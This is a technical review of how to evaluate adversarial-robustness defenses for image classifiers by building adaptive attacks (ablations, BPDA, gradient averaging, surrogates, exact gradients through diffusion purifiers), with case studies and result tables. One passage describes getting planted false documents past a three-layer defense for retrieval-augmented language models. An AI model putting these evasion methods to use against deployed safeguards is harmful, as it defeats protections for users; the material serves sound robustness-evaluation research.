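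Pintor and colleagues examined six additional robust models, and that final check failed on at least some images for all of them. They call those models' evaluations unreliable. That goes somewhat too far, because the check proves that the search can miss adversarial examples, but not that any exist within 8/255.

The table combines these checks with findings from the thirteen case studies. Percentages are accuracy under attack unless marked otherwise.

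| Finding | Tactic to try next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or raises an error | Take it from the logits, or use a differentiable stand-in (BPDA) | Pintor and colleagues cut defensive distillation from 95% to 1% |
| Outputs vary between runs, or the loss jumps under tiny changes | Average the gradient over many draws or nearby points at each step | Pintor and colleagues cut a defense with random image transformations from 32% to 0% |
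| The loss is still improving at the end | Use larger steps, more steps and restarts | The ensemble fell from 48% to 7% |
| The attack beats a copy without preprocessing, but not the real defense | Put the preprocessing into the attack | Pintor and colleagues cut a JPEG defense from 74% to 1% |
| Many components feed one decision | Measure each one's effect and attack those that matter | In the generative classifier, one of four scores mattered; attacking it left under 5% |
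| The logits are abnormally far apart | Use the margin loss, or a loss built on the defense's own decision rule | The nearest-point defense fell from 24% to under 0.5% |
| A detector catches images that fool the classifier | Imitate the logits or features of a clean image from another class | One detector's catch rate fell from 71% to 0% |
| An untargeted attack stalls | Aim at each wrong class in turn, with restarts | A second ensemble fell from just under 20% to under 5% |
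| PGD has converged, but some images hold out | Switch to a different kind of attack, such as Brendel-Bethge or one that needs no gradients | The first ensemble fell from 7% to 0% |
| Even an unlimited budget fails | Recheck the gradient, then change the loss | Pintor and colleagues steered an attack away from a "reject" class and took more steps, cutting accuracy from 75% to 3% |
| Every check passes and accuracy stays up | Report the figure as an upper bound | An adversarially trained network kept 48% |

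## Finding the component that carries the robustness

An attack on every part of a complicated defense at once is hard to optimize, and often only one part matters. To find which part to target, the attacker can run an ablation, removing or freezing one component at a time and measuring robust accuracy after each change.

An attacker can start from the ablations in the defense's own paper. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) presents a defense for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The defense tries to undo attacks at test time by optimizing three objectives. Robust accuracy was 21.3% with the first objective alone and 22.3% with a second, but adding an "escape loss" raised it to 52.3%. An attacker would therefore study the escape loss first. The 30-point gain may not be real, though, because the ablation is only as reliable as the attack used to measure robust accuracy.

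### The procedure

1. Attack the base model alone. Strip away the preprocessing, added randomness, voting and detectors, and run PGD on the bare network with its released weights.
2. Put the components back one at a time. At each stage, try the images that beat the previous version, then attack the new version directly.
3. If the defense adds several terms into one score, print each term for the true class and for its rivals.
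4. Fix the random seed, so that the defense makes the same draws during the attack and the test.
5. Compare the full defense with the same network undefended and, if the defense includes adversarial training, with adversarial training alone.

If the bare network resists attack, its weights provide at least part of the robustness. If its accuracy falls to 0% under attack and jumps when one component is added back, that component either removes adversarial examples or makes them harder to find. The images from step 2 can help tell which. If they also fool the full defense, the component was making adversarial examples harder to find by masking gradients. If they don't, either explanation is still possible, because nobody designed those images to get past the component.

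If the defense's robustness collapses when its random seed is fixed, the defense depends on the attacker not knowing its random draws, so the attack should average over many of them. If the full defense scores no higher than its baseline, the added parts contribute nothing, however well each does in the paper's own tests.

### The generative classifier: four terms, one that matters

The generative classifier, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2019, computes the logit for class k as follows:

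1. An encoder takes the image x and the class k, and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution.
2. The defense draws a latent vector η from that distribution. This is a list of numbers that represents the image in compressed form.
3. One decoder tries to rebuild the image from η, and another tries to predict the label.
4. Four terms make up the score: score = −L_recons − L_CE + log p_prior(η) − log p_posterior(η)
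5. After 10 draws, the logit is the logarithm of the average of exp(score).

L_recons is the squared distance between the image and its reconstruction, and L_CE is the cross-entropy between the predicted label and k. The last two terms measure how likely η is under a standard normal distribution and under the encoder's distribution. The detector rejects an input if its class probabilities are too far from the average for training images of the same class.

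Tramèr and colleagues first tried more PGD steps and more random draws, but neither helped. They then tried random noise with many restarts, and after a few thousand tries the accuracy on MNIST dropped below 50%. This happened because the model's scores vary widely from draw to draw, not because the model is sensitive to noise. The same variation makes it misclassify 5 to 10% of repeated clean queries. Drawing more latent vectors would fix this but make classification slower.

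Next they compared the four terms across classes and found that only L_CE varied much. However large a term is, it affects the prediction only if it differs between classes. Suppose the reconstruction loss is 300 for every class, while the label loss is 0.1 for the true class and 5 for its rival. The reconstruction loss lowers both logits by 300, which leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the label loss determines the prediction.

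Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on L_CE alone, averaged over 100 latent vectors, then tested the resulting images on the defense with its usual 10. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST (at a budget of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (at 8/255). The detector caught only 20% of the MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, even though the attack was not designed to fool it.

To get the rest past the detector, they first tried to minimize its rejection score directly, which was slow and failed. Matching the second decoder's output to its output for a clean image of another class worked 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. Then they noticed something simpler. On CIFAR-10 the defense doesn't work on pixels. It works on features Φ(x) from an intermediate layer of VGG, a standard image classifier, and everything after that layer, detector included, depends on those features alone. So it was enough to minimize

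‖Φ(x′) − Φ(xₜ)‖²

where xₜ is a clean image of another class. This attack succeeded every time.

On MNIST, the best adversarial images worked only 90% of the time. The model also failed on about 10% of clean queries, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected that its randomness caused both failures and fixed the random seed. Clean accuracy stayed the same, and the attack's success rate rose to 100%.

### ME-Net: robustness in the bare classifier

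ME-Net, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019, drops pixels at random and rebuilds the image by matrix estimation, a way of filling in the missing entries of a table. A network trained on rebuilt images then classifies it. Attacks had already broken several similar defenses, but the ME-Net paper included a fairly thorough adaptive evaluation, and Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know what that evaluation had missed.

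The original attack used BPDA, treating all the preprocessing as the identity when computing gradients. It handled the randomness by restarting, which doesn't help much when every step still follows the gradient from a single random mask. With 200 steps, it left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Averaging the gradient over 40 masks at each step (EOT) cut that to 15%.

The attack may have failed to reduce accuracy to 0% because it approximated the preprocessing with the identity function when computing gradients. Dropping pixels has a usable gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues kept the true gradient for that step and used the identity only for the reconstruction. This made the attack slightly worse. The reconstructed images partly explained the result, because on CIFAR-10 the output of the reconstruction method looked much like the masked image it had received.

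They found the source of the robustness while looking for bugs in their own attack. With the preprocessing switched off, they could not push the classifier's accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary undefended network falls to 0% at this budget. The classifier's gradients also looked like recognizable objects. Researchers had previously seen this in adversarially trained networks, but this classifier had only had ordinary training on masked and rebuilt images. Most of the remaining 15% accuracy therefore comes from the weights, which gives some support to Yang and colleagues' idea that such training teaches more robust features.

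The attackers could also use this to judge roughly when to stop, since an attack on the full defense was unlikely to push accuracy far below what they could reach on the bare network. The 10% is only an upper bound, though, and Tramèr and colleagues leave finding a stronger attack as an exercise.

### Why removing one part can mislead

Components interact, so removing them one at a time can mislead. If two detectors catch the same 90% of attacks, removing either one changes nothing, because the other still catches them. Each detector looks useless until you remove both.

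He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, found overlap of this kind when they combined three published detectors on CIFAR-10. One of the detectors looks for unusual values in the network's last hidden layer. Images built to evade either of the other two also evaded this one 92% to 96% of the time, so it added little. Images built against it evaded the others only 18% and 21% of the time. Evading all three together required an average ℓ2 change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 to fool the undefended network, and the change was still invisible.

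An ablation can overstate the robustness of a single component, as results in the same paper show. Feature squeezing is a detector that compares the classifier's outputs on the original image, a version with fewer colors and a smoothed version, and rejects the image if they disagree. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues needed an average change of 0.945 to fool the classifier through color reduction alone, but only 0.601 to beat the full detector. The full detector can't really be that much weaker than one of its parts, because an adversarial image that passes the full comparison will almost always fool the classifier after color reduction too. The search against color reduction alone must have missed smaller changes.

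A component can also hide the weakness of the parts around it. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a 2024 defense, feeds noisy copies of an image at several resolutions to one network and reads class scores from several of its layers. It combines them with an operation called CrossMax, which works in three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest that any layer now gives it.
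3. For each class, return the third-highest value across the layers.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, measured 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and 54.0% with 500 steps of PGD. When they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, the attack worked reliably. To test whether CrossMax supplied all the robustness or masked the gradient, they ran the images made against the averaging version through the intact defense. Accuracy fell to 32.6%, far lower than under direct attack, so masking explained much of the difference between the two versions.

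The attack lowered accuracy to 11.3% when it averaged over the randomness, took more steps and used the margin loss. Taking the better of two attacks for each image lowered accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, where AutoAttack had left 47.9%. These figures, measured on 100 images per dataset, correct those in the paper's first version, in which a bug let the attack exceed its budget.

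If the images had failed against CrossMax, that would not have proved CrossMax robust. For example, AID-purifier, a 2021 defense, adjusts each image to look less adversarial to a trained discriminator before classifying it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) reports that the underlying classifier alone had 49.3% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. When images made against that classifier were passed through the purifier first, accuracy was 56.0%, an apparent gain of almost 7 points. A direct attack on the purifier and classifier together reduced accuracy to 43.8%, more than 5 points below the classifier alone.

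Layered defenses outside image classification fail in similar ways. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-layer defense for systems in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. The attacker plants false documents to change the answer. The first layer screens documents, the second ranks them by trust, and the third takes a vote among three language models. The defense cut the success rate of existing attacks from 79% to 1% on one large collection.

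Records of each layer's decisions showed that nearly all the protection came from the first layer, and within it from a single check for documents that repeat the user's question word for word. That check gave every planted document a score of exactly 0.500, which was also the rejection threshold. When Mohanty and colleagues left the question out and gave each document an ordinary title, all 500 got through. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time against the full defense and 56% of the time with no defense. The other two layers had made things worse, partly because the system sometimes discarded the one genuine document and then took a vote on the rest. On a second collection, the defense made practically no difference.

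### What frozen randomness can show

Fixing a defense's random seed separates the effect of its randomness from the effect of its other components. For one purification defense, Croce and colleagues measured 58.4% robust accuracy with fresh randomness and gradient averaging, and 56.4% with a fixed seed, so randomness added about two points.

Randomness accounts for much of the measured robustness of diffusion purification, a defense that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures from noise. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) measured 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under plain PGD and 59.3% when PGD averaged over draws of the noise. Accuracy was 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, fixing the noise cut accuracy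 from 63.7% to 29.5%.

Liu and Wei call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because a fixed seed gives the attacker the exact random draws, which the attacker wouldn't have under the usual threat model. A defender who draws new noise each time may keep some of the remaining robustness. Fixing the seed is therefore useful for diagnosis, but an attack still has to work on fresh draws to count as a break.

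Their explanation of the remaining 23.7% is more persuasive. With the noise fixed, purification shrinks the neighborhood around an image from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, so a perturbation has less effect by the time it reaches the classifier. This happens even though purification increases the average ℓ2 distance between an attacked image and the clean one from 1.08 to 3.64. More purification shrinks the neighborhood further, and accuracy with fixed noise rose from 0.1% at 10 diffusion steps to 35.3% at 150.

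Varying the strength of a component like this is often more informative than removing it, especially if the rest of the defense can't run without it. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares defenses that compress an image and then restore it, with varying realism, before classification. Under adaptive attacks, the accuracy of a low-realism version collapsed, while two high-realism versions lost only a little. The versions that produced the most realistic images did not have rougher losses or less useful gradients, so gradient masking does not seem to explain their advantage.

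### Comparing a defense with the model underneath

Croce and colleagues compared each of nine defenses with its base model. These defenses run an optimization for each input at test time, either to purify the image or to adjust the network. All figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, except in the row marked otherwise.

| What the defense does at test time | Earlier figure | New attack | Base model alone | Inference time |
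|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation in one layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Adjusts the image with a discriminator (AID-purifier) | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores natural image structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Pushes the image towards the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
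| Takes one purifying gradient step | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Corrects the network's activations (at 2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The first four defenses scored below the robust networks they were supposed to improve. For three of them the loss is only one or two points, too little to prove harm in tests on about 1,000 images. The fourth was also run with smaller batches than in its original evaluation, which may have weakened it. The comparison does show that most of their robustness came from the base model. Only the generative model in the last row added a lot of robustness to an undefended network, and many adversarially trained networks are more robust and need far less computation.

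Reasoning alone could have ruled out the defense that pushes an image towards the predicted class. Making a network more confident in its own answer doesn't change the answer, so any gain in measured robustness has to come from masking. An attack that used only the final labels reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defense. Adversarial images made against the base model reduced it further, to 63.7% in both cases.

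Transferring images from the base model can overstate the full defense's robustness, because AutoAttack by default returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example. If the base model is robust, most of the images transferred to the full defense are therefore clean. For the defense in the first row, this produced a score of 60.9%. The score fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues instead transferred the highest-loss images, including those that hadn't fooled the base model.

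### Defenses that made adversarial training worse

Authors often combine a new component with adversarial training and report a higher score than either gives alone. In three cases on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, adaptive attacks showed that the combination was weaker than adversarial training alone.

| Defense combined with adversarial training | Original result | Adaptive attack | Adversarial training alone |
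|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% | over 40% |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% | 47–50% |
| ME-Net | about 50% | 32% | over 40% |

Tramèr and colleagues give the "over 40%" baseline in their ME-Net case, for the network architecture that both ME-Net and k-winners-take-all used. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues give 47% in one place and about 50% in another.

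The likely cause is a weak attack inside the training loop. If a component masks gradients, the attack produces images that are far from the worst case, and the network learns to classify only those. The same procedure trains an ordinary network on much stronger adversarial examples, because its gradients are usable.

The clearest evidence for this comes from thermometer encoding. Its adversarial training used seven steps of a custom attack on the encoded pixels. On a thermometer-encoded network without adversarial training, that attack left 50% accuracy, whereas BPDA left 0%. The original paper also reported a warning sign. Adversarial images made on a standard adversarially trained network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left 80%. ME-Net's training attack had the flaw described above, with one random mask per step and no averaging.

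A second possible explanation for k-winners-take-all, which Tramèr and colleagues suspected, is that the sudden jumps in its outputs themselves create adversarial examples in places where an ordinary network would be safe. Neither Tramèr and colleagues nor Athalye and colleagues report retraining a defense against the stronger attack, which would have tested how much of the damage came from weak training.

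Even a well-built training attack can optimize the wrong objective. Another of the thirteen defenses trains one detector per class and picks the class with the highest score. Training lowers the scores of the wrong detectors on attacked images, but it doesn't train the correct class's detector to keep its score high on them. With 5% of clean images rejected, an adaptive attack cut robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, again below that of ordinary adversarial training.

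Other combinations did no harm but added almost no robustness. Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend, which purifies images with a generative model, made an adversarially trained network no more robust. Mixup Inference seemed to raise an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 42.5% to about 57% under its authors' adaptive attack, but accuracy was only 43.9% when Tramèr and colleagues included the defense's image blending in each PGD step.

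## Building a differentiable version of the defense

Once the attacker knows which component carries the robustness, gradient descent needs a usable gradient through it. If the component rounds numbers, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If it calls a neural network a hundred times, computing the gradient may take more memory than the machine has. An attacker has five options, listed here from the most faithful to the least:

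1. Rewrite the component in a library that differentiates automatically, such as PyTorch, and use its true gradient.
2. Delete steps that spoil the gradient without changing the answer.
3. Run the real component forward and a differentiable stand-in backward (BPDA).
4. Change variables, so that the search visits only inputs that the component leaves alone.
5. Attack a simplified copy of the defense and try the resulting images on the real one.

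This is an order for trying the attacks, not a ranking of their strength, because even a true gradient can be useless, and a crude approximation can work. The attacker can search for adversarial examples using any version of the defense, but the final score has to come from the original.

### Rewriting and deleting steps

Some components are differentiable even though they don't look it. The sparse Fourier defense keeps the largest coefficients of an image's cosine transform, turns them back into an image and repeats this several times. The coefficients it keeps vary smoothly with the pixels, even though picking the largest ones seems like an abrupt step. Tramèr and colleagues therefore only had to rewrite the loop in a library with automatic differentiation to break the defense with an unmodified Carlini-Wagner attack. Before starting the attack, the attacker should check that the old and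 new versions give the same outputs on the same images.

An attacker can delete steps that preserve the order of the class scores. Softmax, logarithms and division by a positive constant all preserve it, so the attacker can drop them from the end of a network and use the logits.

Another of the thirteen defenses trains a set of networks that each answer a yes-or-no question about the image. It returns the class whose list of correct answers is closest to the networks' outputs. Each network ends in a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the code then takes logarithms that make the gradient numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and logarithms and used the margin loss, which cut accuracy from 57% to below 20% before any further refinement. Because the sigmoids act before the defense combines the outputs, removing them can change which class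 it returns when two are nearly tied. This is one reason to test the finished images with the sigmoids back in place.

### How BPDA works

Suppose a defense runs a preprocessor g on the image x and passes the result, z = g(x), to a classifier with loss L. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the image:

∇ₓL(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇L(z), at z = g(x)

J(x) is the Jacobian of g, a table of how much each output pixel changes with each input pixel. ∇L(z) is easy to compute because it comes from an ordinary network. The difficulty is J(x), which is zero almost everywhere if g rounds.

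If the preprocessor returns nearly the image it received, the attacker can replace its Jacobian J(x) with the identity matrix, which is the Jacobian of a function that returns x unchanged. The gradient with respect to x is then approximately ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss at the preprocessor's output z. Attacks on the 2018 defenses used this approximation.

The attacker runs the image through the real preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at its output, and uses that gradient to update the original image.

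In a one-pixel example, the preprocessor p(x) rounds the pixel x to the nearest quarter, and the model is correct when its score, 0.9 − 2p(x), is positive. At x = 0.35, p(x) is 0.25 and the score is 0.4. Moving x slightly in either direction doesn't change p(x), so the true gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move x. With the identity as the stand-in for p, the gradient of the loss (the negative of the score) is +2, so PGD increases x. One step of 0.05 takes x to 0.40, where p(x) is 0.5 and the score is −0.1, so the model misclassifies the input.

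The substitution isn't strictly valid, because two functions can have similar values and unrelated slopes. It still works because an attack takes steps of finite size. As x goes from 0 to 1, p(x) also goes from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1 even though its slope is 0 at nearly every point.

The general version handles a component anywhere in the network. Let a be the component's input, b = g(a) its output, and ĝ any differentiable function with ĝ(a) ≈ g(a). The backward pass multiplies by the Jacobian of ĝ where it would have used that of g. Every other factor stays the same, and both a and b come from the real forward pass. In code, this takes one line:

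output = ĝ(a) + constant(g(a) − ĝ(a))

Here "constant" means that the library treats the bracket as a fixed number when it differentiates. The output therefore equals g(a), but its gradient is that of ĝ. Athalye and colleagues note that the method also helps when a component's gradient exists but is misleading.

### Why the forward pass has to stay real

Replacing the component on both passes would be simpler, but the attack would then optimize the wrong model. With the identity in both places, the one-pixel score in this copy of the model becomes 0.9 − 2x. At x = 0.40 the copy's score is still 0.1, so the attack reports failure on an input that fools the real model. The copy's label flips only when x passes 0.45, a change of 0.10, although the real label flips at 0.375. Changing the constant from 0.9 to 0.6 reverses the error. The copy's label then flips at 0.30 while the real one still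 flips at 0.375, so an attack that stops at 0.31 returns an input that the real model classifies correctly.

Deep networks add a further problem because the classifier's gradient varies from image to image. The copy supplies this gradient at x, but the real classifier only receives g(x). If the copy uses the identity, the attack targets the bare classifier, and its loss doesn't reflect which perturbations survive the preprocessing. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the component on both the forward and backward passes failed completely against the purifier PixelDefend and was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

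### Choosing the stand-in

With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, because digit k is 1 whenever the value exceeds k/10. The identity won't do as a stand-in, since the output has ten numbers for each input. Athalye and colleagues smoothed the formula and used

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

for digit k. Rounding this up gives the true encoding. (The paper has it rounded down, which would turn every digit into 0, but the attack only needs the slope.) With this stand-in, BPDA left only 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even at half the usual budget, no better than an undefended network.

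The identity was enough for most of the five input transformations that Guo and colleagues proposed for ImageNet in 2018. Athalye and colleagues needed only BPDA against two of them, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels. Cropping and rescaling is random but has a gradient, so they needed only to average over random draws. They combined BPDA with averaging against the other two, which are both random and non-differentiable. One of these drops pixels and fills them in smoothly, and the other rebuilds the image from patches of clean images. The strongest of the five defenses had kept over 60% accuracy in the original tests, but the attack reduced this to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget in the original paper. The model gave every image the wrong label that the attackers had picked at random.

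PixelDefend searches near the input for an image that a generative model considers more probable, adjusting one pixel at a time. Its designers dismissed attacks on the whole pipeline because the gradient would vanish over such a long computation and take too much computing power to calculate. BPDA with the identity function runs PixelDefend on the forward pass but skips it on the backward pass. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%. Athalye and colleagues tested it on their own version of the defense, which used a newer generative model with available trained weights.

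The stand-in has to resemble the component, above all in the direction its output moves when the input changes. If the one-pixel preprocessor rounded 1 − x instead of x, the identity's gradient would have the wrong sign and every step would make the attack worse. A stand-in whose outputs are similar to the component's may still give a poor gradient. *Keep It Real* compares several gradients for defenses that compress and restore an image before classification. The attacker can differentiate the compressor itself, use the identity, or train a U-Net, a standard image-to-image network, to imitate the compressor and differentiate that. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 after ten PGD steps.

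| Compressor | No attack | Its own gradient | Identity | Trained U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, a neural compressor | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| JPEG (own gradient from a smoothed version) | 70.3% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| ELIC, a newer neural compressor | 60.0% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| HiFiC, trained for realistic output | 61.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, at its most realistic setting | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

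Attacking Hyperprior with its true gradient worked about as well as using random noise, even after 400 steps, while the trained imitation broke the defense almost completely. For HiFiC and CRDR, the true gradient was clearly best, and treating the compressor as the identity function left most of the accuracy intact. These two compressors generate plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, so their output probably responds to small input changes in ways that the identity function does not capture.

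No column is lowest in every row, so an attacker should try every available gradient and keep the best result for each image. Ten steps are also too few. In a separate run on 5,000 images, the most realistic version of CRDR kept 36.1% accuracy after 10 steps and 19.2% after 400.

### Changing variables

Some preprocessors project the image onto a set of "natural" images. Defense-GAN does this for MNIST with a generator G, a network trained to turn a random vector z into a realistic digit. Given an input x, the defense uses gradient descent to search for the z that makes G(z) closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x.

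The defense's designers tested it by differentiating through every step of its inner search. Even with no limit on the size of the change, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time against the weakest version and less than 5% against the strongest, which is a sign that the gradient was broken.

Athalye and colleagues avoided the inner search by looking for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. They solved

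minimize ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. They started from the z whose image was closest to x. An ideal projection would leave G(z) alone, since it is already in the set, so the attack only has to differentiate the generator once. After 50,000 steps, which took under a minute per image, it had found an adversarial example for every image. The changes were on average about 1.5 times as large as on an undefended classifier.

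These images failed against the real defense because its search starts at random points and stops after a limited number of steps, so it often ends at a different image even when the generator produced the input. BPDA needs only a differentiable function that roughly matches the defense. It succeeded 45% of the time, which left the defense with 55% accuracy.

That result shows that the idea behind the defense fails, because the set of images it trusts contains adversarial examples. The implementation still has some measured robustness because its search is inaccurate. These experiments don't show how much of that robustness a better attack would remove.

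### Attacking a simplified copy

Sometimes it is easiest to attack a different model that behaves much like the defense. EMPIR, the ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 with a loss they knew to be inconsistent, takes a majority vote among three networks, two of which store their numbers with two to four bits. A vote has no gradient, so they averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. For the low-precision networks, the defense's own code already contained a BPDA-style gradient. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 8/255, although the original evaluation had reported 13.5% at a limit three times as large.

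The average can still favor the true class when the vote doesn't, because fooling two networks is enough to win the vote, but a confident third network can outweigh them in the average. An attack on the copy may therefore keep working on the third network unnecessarily and miss a smaller perturbation that fools only two. If the attack fails to transfer, that is only weak evidence that the real defense is robust. Transfer is still worth trying, since it takes very little work and a success is as good as any other attack.

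### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purifiers have become the main test of these methods since 2022. The best known, DiffPure, first mixes the image with random noise:

x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

The defense first adds noise to the image, and the setting α controls how much of the image remains. A diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, about 100 for CIFAR-10, each of which runs a large neural network. Every step has a gradient, but the usual way of computing gradients takes too much memory because it stores the intermediate results of all 100 network runs at once. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes.

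Early evaluations therefore relied on approximations. Many used BPDA with the identity, which was considered the strongest attack available. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation backward in time. The method needs little memory and is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim proposed attacking a diffusion-based defense through a surrogate. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker differentiates a shorter version of the process and tests the resulting images on the full one. Lee and Kim used the surrogate only when they didn't have enough memory to differentiate the full defense. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

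| Defense | Earlier gradient | Accuracy left | With Lee and Kim's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP, which steers each step towards the input image | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP, an earlier purifier of a similar kind | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO, which repairs images without diffusion | BPDA | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| SODEF, which solves a differential equation in one layer | Adjoint method | 57.8% | 49.3% |

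SODEF was again less robust than its underlying classifier, which keeps 53.7% accuracy under attack on its own. Against DiffPure, BPDA was an even weaker attack than the adjoint method, leaving 81.5% accuracy.

The steering in GDMP is the clearest example of what an identity approximation leaves out. Under BPDA, accuracy was about 75% without steering and with either of two kinds of steering. Under the surrogate, accuracy was 38.4% without steering, 24.1% with one kind and 6.9% with the other. Steering lets the attacked image directly influence every step, but BPDA ignores everything between the input and the output.

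Lee and Kim recommend differentiating the full process where possible and using the surrogate only when memory runs out, but *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) cites their study as the reason for taking all its gradients from a surrogate. Lee and Kim also proposed their own purifier and tested it mainly with the attack that had beaten the others. *Keep It Real* criticizes them for not designing a new attack against it.

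### Exact gradients, and how they went wrong

Checkpointing computes the exact gradient without storing every step's intermediate results. On the forward pass, the attacker saves only the image that enters each denoising step. On the backward pass, the attacker works backward from the last step, rerunning each one from its saved image to recover the intermediate results, computing the gradient through it, and then discarding those results. Memory then holds the intermediate results of one network run and a hundred small images, but each step runs twice. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports almost constant memory use for up to 1,000 steps with a similar method, on hardware where storing everything failed before 30 steps.

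This should have settled the matter, but *ADBM* (2024) still judged the existing tests of DiffPure insufficient, including one with checkpointing. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then examined the gradient code of earlier attacks and found five problems:

- **Too few random draws.** Most attacks averaged over 10 to 20 purifications. The gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64.
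- **Mismatched times.** A widely used solver stores the time in a different number format from the code that reruns the steps. The rounding differences add up, and at DiffPure's usual setting the error was as large as the gradient itself.
- **Fresh noise on the rerun.** A repeated step has to use the same random numbers as the first time. This matters little for DiffPure but can ruin the gradient of purifiers whose steering is itself random.
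- **Missing paths.** In a steered purifier the input also affects the result through the steering. Simple checkpointing leaves this path out, and following it often requires second derivatives, which the libraries switch off by default.
- **A misapplied surrogate.** The code for one attack ran the forward pass in small steps and the backward pass in large ones, so the gradients belonged to a process that nobody had run.

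The last fault was in the code for *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), an attack that concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients, along with DiffAttack, which adds a loss at each denoising step, and a plain attack. In the table, an image counts as correct only if all ten of its purifications get the right label.

| Attack | DiffPure, earlier code | DiffPure, corrected | GDMP, earlier code | GDMP, corrected |
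|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack with full gradient | 36.9% | 17.2% | 31.1% | 7.0% |
| DiffAttack | 33.8% | 15.6% | 37.7% | 3.9% |
| DiffHammer | 22.7% | 10.2% | 27.5% | 7.8% |
| BPDA with the identity | 32.8% | – | 27.7% | – |

With the earlier code, attacks using the supposedly exact gradient did worse than attacks using the identity in its place. Correcting the gradients removed most of the advantage of the specialized attacks. When Kassis and colleagues scored DiffPure by majority vote over ten purifications, its robust accuracy was 39.5% under both the plain attack and DiffAttack, 38.3% under DiffHammer, and 72.3% under BPDA. The gap between 39.5% and 38.3% is three images out of 256. These figures are easier to compare than those in the table, where the earlier results come from another group's tests and the plain attack changed from PGD to AutoAttack along with the code.

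The exact gradient has a smaller advantage over a properly built surrogate. Using the exact gradient and one purification per image, Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.1%. Lee and Kim had already reduced it to 46.8% and 51.1% on two classifiers with the surrogate, although they used 200 steps and Kassis and colleagues used only 10.

Missing gradient paths distorted the evaluation most in MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the generation. If the gradient computation omits the steering, no gradient reaches the input. The published robust accuracy was 92.7%. With the missing path restored, it was 25.8% by majority vote over 128 purifications, and 2.7% if a single wrong label counts as a break. The stricter count partly explains the 2.7%, but a majority vote should help the defense, so the scoring probably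 doesn't explain the fall to 25.8%.

Kassis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why exact gradients work so well. Purification is supposed to remove adversarial changes by returning the image to the set of natural images, but the denoiser is itself a neural network with exploitable errors. The gradient through it leads the attack to inputs for which the denoiser produces an adversarial image. The attacker controls only what the network receives at each step and never changes its weights, so the theorem's description of this as modifying the denoiser's parameters is misleading.

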